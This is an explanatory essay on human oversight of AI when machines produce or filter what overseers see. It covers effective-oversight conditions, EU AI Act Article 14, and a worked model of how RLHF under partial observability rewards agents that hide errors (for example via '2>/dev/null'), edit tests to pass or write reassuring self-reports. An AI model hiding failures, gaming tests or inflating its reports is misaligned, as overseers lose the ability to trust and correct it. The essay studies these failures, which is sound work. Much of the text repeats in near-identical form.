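# Human oversight of AI when machines produce or filter what the overseer sees

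## What does human oversight assume about what the overseer sees?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the supervision of an AI system by at least one person, usually someone with the authority to change what the system does or undo its effects. Overseers include a radiologist who checks a diagnostic program's findings, an employee who watches a fleet of driverless cars from a control room, and a contractor who rates a chatbot's answers during its training. Each must judge an AI system's behaviour and correct, approve or stop it.

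Few overseers directly watch the behaviour they oversee. Most rely on recordings, logs, reports and screens, and machines now produce or filter much of what these show. A mediator is any machine between an event and the overseer that generates, selects or alters what the overseer perceives. The observation channel is the path from the event to the overseer's senses, through sensor, processing, selection and display. Oversight assumes that this channel is sound, meaning that what the overseer perceives depends on the event in a way the overseer understands well enough to act on.

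### Judging in training and supervising in use

The best-known form of oversight during training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human judges compare two answers from a language model to the same request and pick the better one. The developer uses many such choices to fit a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score $r$. In the usual formulation, the chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is $1/(1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))})$, so equal scores mean an even chance and a lead of two points means about 88 per cent. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. This basic procedure relies on what the judges thought, given the evidence they had, and doesn't directly measure whether an answer is true or a task was completed. If a bad answer looks good to the judges, training reinforces the features that made it look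 good.

The other setting is supervision of a system already in use, which is the focus of most of the legal and psychological literature. In the summer of 2025, researchers met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, to work out what such supervision requires. Their report, *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), defines oversight as monitoring AI-supported tasks and intervening in them, "typically at runtime", to reduce risk sufficiently. The full framework followed a few months later in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which separates a task layer (the AI system, its users and their organisation) from an oversight layer that surrounds it. People in the oversight layer monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene, then repeat the loop by monitoring the result.

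The oversight layer is often divided further among people with different roles. Some people correct single outputs in real time, developers look for drift across many cases, and compliance officers enforce rules and contracts. Developers may work from aggregates and compliance officers from other people's reports, so their observation channels can have more steps where information can be lost than the channel of the person at the machine.

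Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, define these terms differently. They reserve "control" for what prevents failures before or during operation, which includes RLHF, and "oversight" for governance and review after the fact. But they also call the ability to detect failures the fundamental requirement of oversight, and they point out that an audit of logs works only if the auditor can establish what happened. The ability to detect failures is required in both settings, whatever they are called.

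### The four conditions

When is oversight effective? Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give an answer that the Dagstuhl group later adopted. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they hold that a person does this effectively if and only if four conditions are met:

- **Causal power.** The person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives only what they call a pseudo-option.
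- **Epistemic access.** The person has "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation". This covers what the system is doing, which risks are present, which interventions exist and what each would bring about.
- **Self-control.** The person can decide on any available course of action and follow it through. Someone whose job is so dull that attention inevitably wanders fails here.
- **Fitting intentions.** The person wants to reduce the risk. A racist who supervises a university admissions system and overrides the high rankings of people of colour has the other three conditions and fails this one.

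All four come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the setting. Sterz and colleagues also argue that the first three together amount to moral responsibility, so on their account an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions.

The knowledge condition depends on the observation channel. An overseer who watches a convincing but false picture may have detailed, confident beliefs about the situation but does not know what is going on. The other conditions cannot make up for this. A working stop button does not help if the overseer sees no reason to press it, and a well-intentioned, attentive overseer will take the action that would be right if the picture were true. On the formula above, such an overseer is also not morally responsible for the failure, which matters to any organisation that appoints an overseer partly to have somebody answerable.

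Sterz and colleagues mostly leave unspoken the assumption that the overseer's information is genuine. They list sixteen factors that help or hinder oversight, including training, exhaustion, time pressure and the intelligibility of outputs. The list is only illustrative, but none of the sixteen concerns whether the information is genuine. The Dagstuhl framework comes a little closer to addressing this. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, the task of telling a weak signal from background noise, and say that success depends on the "availability and quality" of cues. But a well-made forgery can meet all three of their preconditions, which are that the relevant cues reach the overseer and that the overseer notices them and interprets them correctly.

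Overseers are also badly placed to notice when they lack accurate information. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on decision support in oversight, found that participants who had no meaningful choice before a drone crash felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and perceived a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. This suggests that people's sense of how much they know is tied to their power to affect the outcome. The finding concerns how informed people felt, though, and a person with a working button and a falsified feed could feel very well informed.

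### One event, followed along the channel

Gaube and colleagues use an example from radiology in which an AI tool examines head CT scans for acute bleeding, highlights suspect regions and attaches a probability. Suppose a patient has a small bleed, the tool misses it, and a radiologist is there to catch the error.

The *event* is the bleed. Software can't change it, but in other kinds of work a machine can change the event itself. For example, a coding agent can edit a test so that the test passes. The *sensor* is the scanner. If its automatic settings produce thick slices, each slice averages the bleed with the tissue around it, which reduces the contrast. In *processing*, software turns X-ray measurements into an image, and neural networks can help by removing noise. A network that has learned what brains usually look like may smooth a faint bleed into normal tissue or add texture that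 isn't in the measurements.

A sorting program can also *select* what the radiologist sees, by ordering the worklist or deciding which scans a person looks at. Sterz and colleagues count such preselection as an aid to epistemic access. In their example, a hiring tool sets aside the applicants whom the AI obviously evaluated fairly, so the reviewer has fewer files to study. This benefit is real, but if the sorting program marks our patient's scan as obviously fine, the radiologist never applies any skill to it.

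At the *display* step, the viewing software draws a coloured box in the wrong place and prints a low probability beside it. At the *perception* step, between screen and eye, most radiologists still look at the screen directly or through ordinary glasses. A pass-through headset, which shows the surroundings as processed camera video, would put a machine at this step too, and it could alter how anything in the room looks.

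An AI's suggestion can distort a radiologist's judgement even when the radiologist can see the images. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, collects evidence on this in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). In one study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside AI suggestions. When a suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. This effect is known as automation bias. As a partial remedy, Sterz and colleagues discuss withholding the machine's answer until the person has formed a view of the case.

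*Intervention* comes last. The radiologist corrects the report, and software carries the correction back. The software can record the change without applying it and still show a green tick. The radiologist learns whether a correction has taken effect through the same observation channel as everything else, so a fault there can hide both the original error and the failure to fix it.

### Who controls the mediator?

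The same false picture can have quite different origins, and a defence that suits one may be useless against another.

When a machine gives an overseer a false picture, often nobody intended it. The EDPS recounts a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing the highway against a bright sky. The driver could still see the road through the windscreen, but a remote supervisor who relied on the car's list of detected objects would not have seen the truck. Unintended errors like this have causes that engineers can study. They also recur under similar conditions, so testers can look for them and estimate how common they are, at least for conditions somebody thought to test.

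A third party may control the mediator instead. For example, an intruder in the hospital network could remove a bleed from the image after it leaves the scanner. Average error rates are of little use in this case because the attacker chooses when the image is wrong. Gaube and colleagues note, in a single sentence, that oversight architectures can themselves become targets. Still, keeping intruders out of a channel is a familiar security problem, though a hard one.

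The hardest case is when the AI being judged controls part of what the overseer sees, as when a coding agent writes the summary of its own changes. Reporting is a legitimate part of the agent's job, so security measures that keep out intruders don't remove its access. It may also have information about its work that the overseer lacks. If training rewarded reports that people approved of, the agent may, even without malice, write reassuring reports because they scored well.

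In practice the cases overlap. An outsider can plant instructions that steer the AI's own report. A bias that comes from training on approval may look like ordinary error to the overseer, but it is worse because it tends to make intervention less likely.

### What Article 14 requires, and from when

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the most prominent legal statement of the overseer's role. It covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, for instance in recruitment, education, policing and border control. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the consolidated text as of July 2026, requires designers to build these systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The provider must build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the organisation that deploys it, or do both.

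Overseers must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor it for anomalies; stay aware of automation bias; interpret the output correctly; disregard, override or reverse it; and halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

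Of the four conditions, the list covers causal power well and epistemic access in part. Sterz and colleagues observe that it refers to understanding the system's output but not its input. The article also does not explicitly require that the overseer's evidence be authentic or come from anywhere other than the system itself. If two people separately confirm a face match from the same altered image, both will be wrong. Article 15 of the Act requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who try to alter a system's outputs, but this does not address a system that reports on itself.

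Langer and colleagues record two further points that the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg made at the Dagstuhl seminar. The first is that the Act contains little about technical design, so the choice of measures falls mainly to the provider. The second is that the oversight duties do not apply to AI that is only "intended to perform a preparatory task", though she left open how far this exception reaches. A program that sorts or summarises files before a person decides might well qualify. If so, the oversight duties would not cover some of the mediators on which an overseer depends.

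These requirements are not yet binding. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. High-risk systems on the market before those dates must comply only if their design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

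Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, with the rest in development. Those unfinished standards could still cover the channel through which overseers get their information.

### Have instruments not always done this?

One can object that people have long relied on machines to see what they monitor. An air traffic controller never directly sees most of the aircraft on the radar screen, and a pathologist needs a microscope to see cells. Manheim and Homewood mention the car's speedometer, which measures speed better than the driver's senses do. If having a machine between people and what they monitor ruined oversight, none of these people could do their jobs.

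I think most of this is right.

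## What does human oversight assume about what the overseer sees?

Human oversight of AI is the supervision of an AI system by at least one person, usually someone with the authority to change what the system does or undo its effects. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines it in roughly these terms. Overseers include a radiologist who checks a diagnostic program's findings, an employee who watches a fleet of driverless cars from a control room, and a contractor who rates a chatbot's answers during its training. Each has to judge an AI system's behaviour and correct, approve or stop it.

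Most overseers rely on recordings, logs, reports and screens rather than watching the behaviour directly, and machines now produce or filter much of that material. A mediator is any machine between an event and the overseer that generates, selects or alters what the overseer perceives. The observation channel is the whole path from the event to the overseer's senses, through sensor, processing, selection and display. Oversight assumes that this channel is sound, meaning that what the overseer perceives depends on what happened, in a way the overseer understands well enough to act on.

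### Judging in training and supervising in use

The best-known form of oversight during training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer shows human judges two answers from a language model to the same request, and they pick the better one. The developer uses many such choices to fit a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score $r$. In the usual formulation, the chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is $1/(1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))})$, so equal scores mean an even chance and a lead of two points means about 88 per cent. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. The training signal comes from what the judges thought, based on the evidence they had. This basic procedure does not directly measure whether an answer is true or whether the model did the work it describes, so if a bad answer looks good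 to the judges, training strengthens whatever made it look good.

The other setting is supervision of a system already in use, which is the focus of most of the legal and psychological literature. Researchers met at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany in the summer of 2025 to work out what such supervision requires. Their report, *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), defines oversight as monitoring AI-supported tasks and intervening in them, "typically at runtime", to reduce risk sufficiently. The full framework followed the next spring in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which separates a task layer (the AI system, its users and their organisation) from an oversight layer around it. People in the oversight layer work in a loop of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening, then monitoring the result.

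The oversight layer often splits further into several roles. Some people correct single outputs in real time, developers look for drift across many cases, and compliance officers enforce rules and contracts. Developers may work from aggregated data and compliance officers from other people's reports, so their observation channels can be longer than that of the person at the machine, with more points where information can be lost.

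Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, draw the distinction differently. They use "control" for measures that act before or during operation, including RLHF, and "oversight" for governance and review after the fact. But they also call the ability to detect failures the fundamental requirement of oversight, and they point out that an audit of logs works only if the auditor can establish what happened. Someone judging a model's outputs during training needs to be able to detect failures as much as someone supervising a system in operation does.

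### The four conditions

Sterz and colleagues hold that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and that an overseer is effective at this if and only if they meet four conditions. The Dagstuhl group later adopted this account. The first condition is causal power, meaning that the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives only what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. The second is epistemic access, or "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation", which covers what the system is doing, which risks are present, which interventions exist and what each would bring about. The third is self-control, meaning that the overseer can decide on any available course of action and follow it through. Someone whose job is so dull that their attention inevitably wanders lacks it. The fourth is fitting intentions. A racist who supervises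 a university admissions system and overrides the high rankings of people of colour may meet the other three conditions but fails this one.

All four conditions come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the setting. Sterz and colleagues also argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together amount to moral responsibility. They therefore describe an effective overseer as a morally responsible one with fitting intentions.

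The "knowledge" condition depends on the observation channel. A person who sees a convincing but false picture may have detailed, confident beliefs about the situation but does not know what is going on. The other conditions cannot make up for this. A working stop button does not help if the overseer sees no reason to press it, and a well-intentioned, attentive overseer will do exactly what the false picture makes seem right. Under the formula, such an overseer is also not morally responsible for the failure, which matters to any organisation that appoints an overseer partly to have someone answerable.

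This assumption is mostly unstated. Sterz and colleagues list sixteen factors that help or hinder oversight, including training, exhaustion, time pressure and the intelligibility of outputs. The list is only illustrative, but none of the sixteen concerns whether the information is genuine. The Dagstuhl framework comes a little closer. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, the task of telling a signal from background noise, and say that success depends on the "availability and quality" of cues. However, their three preconditions are that the relevant cues reach the overseer, who notices them and interprets them correctly. A forged cue can meet all three if the overseer correctly understands its apparent meaning.

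Overseers are also badly placed to notice the problem. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on decision support in oversight, found that participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who did, and perceived a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone crash in the scenario. The power to affect an outcome and the feeling of being informed about it therefore seem to be linked. But the finding concerns how informed people felt, and a person with a working button and a falsified feed could still feel very well informed.

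### One event, followed along the channel

Gaube and colleagues give an example from radiology in which an AI tool examines CT scans of the head for acute bleeding, highlights suspect regions and attaches a probability. Suppose the tool misses a patient's small bleed, and a radiologist is there to catch the miss.

The *event* is the bleed. Software can't change the bleed, but in other kinds of work a machine can change the event itself. For example, a coding agent can edit a test so that it passes. The *sensor* is the scanner. If automatic settings choose thick slices, each slice averages the bleed with the tissue around it, which reduces the contrast. In *processing*, software turns X-ray measurements into an image and may use a neural network to remove noise. A network that has learned what brains usually look like can make a faint bleed look like normal tissue, or add texture that isn't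 in the measurements.

The next case is *selection*, in which a sorting program orders the radiologist's worklist or decides which scans a person sees at all. Sterz and colleagues count such preselection as an aid to epistemic access. Their example is a hiring tool that sets aside the applicants whom the AI evaluated in an obviously fair way, so that the reviewer has fewer files to study. This is useful, but if the sorting program marks our patient's scan as obviously fine, the radiologist never gets to apply their skill to it.

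At the *display* step, the viewing software may draw a coloured box in the wrong place and print a low probability beside it. At the *perception* step, most radiologists still look at the screen directly or through a pair of glasses. A pass-through headset, which shows the surroundings as processed camera video, would put a machine at this step too, and it could change how anything in the room looks.

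A machine's suggestion can distort a radiologist's *judgement* even when the images are in plain view. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions alongside. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their level of experience. Psychologists call this automation bias. Sterz and colleagues discuss withholding the machine's answer until the person has formed a view of the case, as a partial remedy.

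The last step is *intervention*. The radiologist corrects the report, and software carries the correction back. The software can record the change without applying it and still show a green tick. The radiologist learns whether a correction has taken effect through the same observation channel as everything else, so a fault in that channel can hide both the original error and the failure to fix it.

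### Who controls the mediator?

The same false picture can have quite different origins, and a defence that suits one may be useless against another.

When a system gives its overseer a false picture, often nobody intended it. In 2016, as the EDPS recounts, a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing the highway against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal. Engineers can study the causes of such errors. The errors tend to recur under similar conditions, so testers can look for them and estimate how common they are, at least for conditions that somebody thought to test. The Tesla's driver could also look through the windscreen, but a remote supervisor who relied on the car's own list of detected objects could not have seen the truck.

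A third party may instead control the mediator. For example, an intruder in the hospital network could remove a bleed from the image after it leaves the scanner. We can learn little about this case from average error rates because the attacker chooses when the image is wrong. Gaube and colleagues note, in a single sentence, that oversight architectures can themselves become targets. Still, keeping outsiders like this intruder out of a channel is a familiar security problem, even if a hard one.

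Oversight gets harder when the AI being judged controls part of what the overseer sees, as when a coding agent summarizes its own changes. Security against intruders doesn't solve this, because the agent has legitimate access as part of its job. The agent may also have information about its work that the overseer lacks. If training rewarded reports that people approved of, the agent may write reassuring reports because they scored well, without anything like malice.

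In practice the cases overlap. An outsider can plant instructions that steer the AI's own report, and a bias that comes from training on approval may look to the overseer like ordinary error. That bias is worse than ordinary error because it skews what the overseer sees in a way that makes intervention less likely.

### What Article 14 requires, and from when

The most prominent legal statement of the overseer's role is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, for instance in recruitment, education, policing and border control. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text as of July 2026, requires designers to build these systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The provider must build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for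 the organisation that deploys it, or do both.

Overseers must be able to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate": understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor it for anomalies; stay aware of automation bias; interpret the output correctly; disregard, override or reverse it; and halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

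Of the four conditions, the list covers causal power well and epistemic access in part. Sterz and colleagues observe that it covers understanding the system's output but not its input. The article also does not explicitly require that the evidence before the overseer be authentic, or that any of it come from outside the system. Two people who separately confirm a face match from the same altered image will both be wrong. Article 15 of the Act requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who try to alter a system's outputs, but that requirement does not address a system that reports on itself.

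Langer and colleagues record two further points that the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg raised at the Dagstuhl seminar. The Act says little about technical design, so it is mainly the provider who chooses the measures. The oversight duties also do not apply to AI that is only "intended to perform a preparatory task", though she left open how far this exception reaches. The maker of a program that sorts or summarises files before a person decides might well invoke it. If that succeeded, the law would exempt some of the systems that overseers depend on for their information.

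Article 14 does not apply yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. High-risk systems on the market before those dates generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

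Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one standard for high-risk systems as published, on quality management, and the rest as still in development. The drafters of those standards therefore have time to address the observation channel.

### Have instruments not always done this?

One can object that relying on machines to see is not new. An air traffic controller never directly sees most of the aircraft on the radar screen, and a pathologist can't see cells without a microscope. Manheim and Homewood mention the car's speedometer, which measures speed better than the driver's own senses do. If relying on a machine to observe something prevented oversight, none of these people could do their jobs.

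The objection is right that mediation is not a problem in itself. An overseer with a good instrument often knows more than one relying on unaided senses. But people can rely on a speedometer because somebody has compared it with known speeds, so the size of its errors is known, and because its reading does not depend on whether the driver is about to brake.

A little arithmetic shows how much hangs on this. What an overseer learns from a picture depends on how often that picture appears when something is wrong, compared with how often it appears when all is well:

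$$\frac{P(\text{bleed}\mid\text{picture})}{P(\text{no bleed}\mid\text{picture})}=\frac{P(\text{bleed})}{P(\text{no bleed})}\times\frac{P(\text{picture}\mid\text{bleed})}{P(\text{picture}\mid\text{no bleed})}$$

Human oversight also assumes that the overseer's trust in what they see is calibrated to its reliability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 50 of the scans an AI tool passes as clear hides a bleed, and that the image looks clean to the radiologist in 5 per cent of those cases and in 95 per cent of the truly clear ones. If the image looks clean, the chance of a bleed drops from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 930. Now suppose a mediating system erases every bleed from the images. Every scan with a bleed now looks clean, so the chance of a bleed after a clean look is about 1 in 48, no lower than before the radiologist looked. The radiologist, who still trusts the old figures, believes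 it is 1 in 930.

An AI mediator can differ from an instrument such as a speedometer in two ways. First, its errors can look plausible. A broken speedometer sticks at zero or jumps about, but a generative model that lacks information can fill the gap with something that looks just like a correct picture. Second, it may have learned from the overseer's approval, which would tilt its errors toward what the overseer approves.

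Calibration also assumes that the mediator behaves the same way under test as in use. The standard cautionary example is Volkswagen, which programmed its diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run cleaner during it. The measuring equipment worked correctly and recorded clean exhaust.

So some AI tools are similar to conventional instruments. A noise-removing network is close to a microscope if it was trained on known images, stays fixed after training, and has passed trials on dummy heads with inserts of known size. A language model that summarises its own work for the person grading it is very different from a microscope, however accurate it has been so far.

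### Can people oversee machine vision at all?

Santuber, Costa Morais and Tica (2026) take a more radical position from legal theory. *Dis/ordering AI–Human Oversight* argues that "from a technical perspective, human oversight is not possible", citing their earlier work for the technical case. The argument relies on what media theorists call operational images. A photograph refers to something a person could have seen, but the images inside an AI system are strings of values that only other machines can read, and they refer to statistical abstractions. The interface shows a further image, made to satisfy the viewer. On this view, Article 14 gives people a stop button for a process they cannot see.

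The description is fair, and even a heat map or a highlighted box is a product of mediation. But the conclusion is too strong. A CT scanner's raw measurements are also a mass of numbers that no doctor reads, yet doctors still find bleeds. The radiologist has to judge whether this patient is bleeding, and a second scan or an operation can settle that without anyone learning to process images as the network does. Sterz and colleagues require only that an overseer have sufficient knowledge, and they accept that the overseer may be ignorant of a good deal.

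The argument is stronger where the overseer has nothing to inspect directly. In 2017 the police in Durham, in the north of England, began using a program called HART that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision and, according to the EDPS, frequently followed the program. Officers cannot inspect an offence that has not happened, so the remaining checks are to examine the input data and to compare predictions with outcomes over many cases. That work is more for developers and auditors than for the officer handling the case.

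Manheim and Homewood identify more specific limits, which are easier to defend because the reasons for them can be stated and checked. Some systems, such as low-level fuel injection control, act too fast for anyone to step in. Others act in ways that people do not understand well enough. Their example is a language model that changes code in a complex system, where even the developers often cannot tell what a change will do. Real-time oversight fails in these cases, but tests or formal guarantees may partly replace it.

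Santuber and colleagues propose turning oversight into contestation, a public practice of disputing what AI systems decide. They built an installation, shown at the Ars Electronica festival in Linz in 2025, in which visitors face many buttons instead of one. This may have merit as politics, but it doesn't solve the problem of evidence. People who dispute a decision have to show what the system did and on what basis. They will usually depend on records that the system or its operator produced, and have less access to those records than the official overseer had.

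## What does an AI learn when its judge sees only part of what happened?

People who judge an AI system during its training also depend on records, and the system learns from their judgments. In 2017 OpenAI researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using feedback from people who watched videos of its attempts. Sometimes the hand was in front of the ball and only appeared to be holding it, but the viewers approved. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, count this as an early case of people rewarding the wrong behaviour because they were mistaken about what the AI had done.

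The viewers had partial observability, meaning that the judge sees only some of what happened while the AI may see more. This is now common. An assistant that searches the web or runs commands does most of its work out of the user's sight, and the user still rates the result thumbs up or thumbs down.

### From what happened to what the judge rewards

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) built a mathematical model of training under these conditions. The world passes through a sequence of states $\vec s$, such as the conditions of a computer while an agent works on it. Each state has a reward, and these rewards add up to the sequence's return $G(\vec s)$, which measures how well things actually went by the judge's own values. The AI sees the states, but the judge sees only observations, such as the lines of a log. In the simplest version, a fixed rule $O$ determines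 which observations each sequence produces.

Different sequences can produce the same observations, so the judge has to guess what lies behind them. The model represents this guess as a belief $B(\vec s'\mid\vec o)$, the probability that the judge gives to each possible sequence $\vec s'$ after seeing the observations $\vec o$. The judge then values a run at its average return under that belief:

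$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s)=\sum_{\vec s'}B(\vec s'\mid O(\vec s))\,G(\vec s')$$

When the judge compares two runs, the usual RLHF formula gives the chance of each choice, with these averages as the scores.

Standard RLHF assumes that the judge saw everything. The choice probabilities determine the difference in score between any two runs, so with enough comparisons the algorithm recovers $G_{\text{obs}}$, up to a constant, and treats it as the true return. It then searches for the policy (the AI's rule for choosing actions) with the highest average $G_{\text{obs}}$. Lang and colleagues write this average as $J_{\text{obs}}$ and the true average return as $J$. Training therefore maximises how good events look to the judge, even if the judge is careful and honest.

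The model assumes that the judge has stable values, averages correctly over the possibilities and makes only random mistakes. Lang and colleagues call this assumption optimistic and expect problems at least as bad with real people.

### An installation that can fail silently

In their main example, an agent installs software and the judge reads the log. The agent can add `2>/dev/null` to a command, which discards error messages. The version below has simpler rules and invented numbers.

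An installation succeeds 60 per cent of the time. Success is worth 5, a visible failure −3 and a hidden failure −4, because the user would rather know. Success prints no message, so a silent log can mean either that the installation worked or that it failed and the agent hid the error. If the judge reads silence as success with probability $b$, silence looks worth

$$5b-4(1-b)=9b-4$$

An agent that hides errors always produces silence, so its work looks worth $9b-4$. An open agent produces silence 60 per cent of the time and a visible failure the other 40 per cent, so its work looks worth $0.6(9b-4)-0.4\times 3$, which simplifies to $5.4b-3.6$. Hiding scores higher whenever $b$ exceeds 1/9.

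At $b=0.9$, the judge values hiding at 4.1 and openness at 1.26, but their true values are 1.4 and 1.8. Training on this judge's feedback therefore selects hiding by a wide margin, even though it is the worse policy.

The threshold of 1/9 is very low. Openness scores higher than hiding errors only if the judge is at least 89 per cent sure that a silent log hides a failure. Even a judge who knew that this agent always hides its errors would not be that sure, because 60 per cent of its silent logs are successes. At $b=0.6$, the judge would value a silent log at 1.4 and a visible failure at −3.

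The judge doesn't know which policy produced which log. An open agent is silent only when it has succeeded, so a judge who knew that the agent was open would value its work at the correct 1.8. Lang and colleagues prove that, in general, $J_{\text{obs}}$ equals $J$ if the judge knows the exact policy and reasons perfectly about it, though they call this case unrealistic.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

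Lang and colleagues classify what goes wrong by splitting the judge's error in two. A run's overestimation error is the amount by which it looks better than it is, or zero if it doesn't. Its underestimation error is the amount by which it looks worse than it is, or zero if it doesn't. Averaging these errors over the runs a policy produces gives $\overline{E}^+$ and $\overline{E}^-$, respectively.

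A policy shows *deceptive inflation* relative to a reference policy if the judge overestimates it more (a higher $\overline{E}^+$) and it scores better (a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$). At $b=0.9$, each hidden failure looks 8.1 points better than it is, and hidden failures make up 40 per cent of the runs, so hiding has an $\overline{E}^+$ of 3.24. Openness has an $\overline{E}^+$ of zero. The definition does not require the AI to intend to deceive anyone.

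A policy shows *overjustification* if it has a lower $\overline{E}^-$ and a lower $J$. The AI corrects the judge's undue pessimism but performs worse overall as a result. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends all of a weekly hour with an adviser proving how much work got done, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

The installation can go wrong in this way too. Suppose a third command prints a full log whatever happens, and having to read the log lowers the value of a success from 5 to 4.

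| Command | True value | Looks worth at $b=0.9$ | Looks worth at $b=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show errors only | 1.8 | 1.26 | −0.9 |
| Hide errors | 1.4 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| Print a full log | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The AI learns to hide errors from a trusting judge and to produce unnecessary documentation for a more suspicious one. Neither judge teaches it the best policy, which is to show only errors.

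The central theorem in *When Your AIs Deceive You* is that at least one of the two failures must occur under certain conditions. Observations must be deterministic, so that each state always produces the same observation. The policy that training selects must be optimal for appearances but not in fact, and the comparison policy must be optimal in fact but not for appearances. The proof is short once we write the judge's view as the truth plus the errors:

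$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)=J(\pi)+\overline{E}^+(\pi)-\overline{E}^-(\pi)$$

The selected policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the truly optimal policy. So it must have a higher $\overline{E}^+$, a lower $\overline{E}^-$, or both. A higher $\overline{E}^+$ together with the higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ is deceptive inflation, and a lower $\overline{E}^-$ together with the lower $J$ is overjustification. Determinism ensures that standard RLHF learns $G_{\text{obs}}$.

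*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as an inequality. A worse policy can look optimal only if the judge's error favours it by at least as much as it loses in true value. In the installation, hiding loses 0.4 in true value, and the error favours it by 3.24.

The theorem doesn't apply when the policy that looks best is also the best, and it assumes unlimited feedback and perfect optimisation. Lang and colleagues also ran small simulations with an artificial judge. In their main installation example, the agent switched from hiding errors to logging openly exactly where the theory predicted. In a second example, the predictions held in all but four cases.

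### Correcting for what the judge cannot see

The problem arises partly because the algorithm assumes the judge saw everything. Lang and colleagues propose modeling what the judge cannot see. If the developer knows the judge's belief $B$, the algorithm can search for a true return that would explain the judge's choices given that belief.

Whether this works depends on how much the choices reveal. Return to the installation with the first two commands, and call the values of success and hidden failure $S$ and $H$. Comparisons never fix the zero point, so set a visible failure at −3. The developer knows that $b=0.9$ and learns from the judge's choices that silence looks worth 4.1. That gives one equation with two unknowns:

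$$0.9S+0.1H=4.1$$

The true values, $S=5$ and $H=-4$, satisfy it. So do $S=4$ and $H=5$, which would make a hidden failure better than a success. More feedback of the same kind won't show which pair is correct, because a judge would make the same choices with either pair.

Lang and colleagues call what remains the *ambiguity*. A change to the return belongs to it if some assignment of rewards to states could produce that change and if the change averages to zero under the judge's belief, whatever the judge observes. In symbols, the ambiguity is $\ker B\cap\operatorname{im}\Gamma$, where $\Gamma$ is the map from rewards to returns. If it contains only zero, the judge's choices identify the true return up to a constant. Otherwise the algorithm may pick a wrong return, and in one of their examples some of the returns it could pick lead to even worse policies than uncorrected RLHF does.

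More varied observations can remove the ambiguity. Suppose some of the logs come from a machine on which the agent cannot suppress errors, and the judge knows this. If a log from that machine shows no errors, the agent must have succeeded, so the judge's choices reveal that $S=5$, and the equation above then gives $H=-4$.

The developer also needs a good estimate of $b$. Lang and colleagues prove that, if there is no ambiguity, sufficiently small errors in the assumed belief cause only small errors in the inferred return. But the errors in the assumed belief may have to be very small. If the developer puts $b$ at 0.88 instead of 0.9, the same calculation gives $H=-2.5$, so a hidden failure seems better than a visible one and the corrected training still teaches the agent to hide errors.

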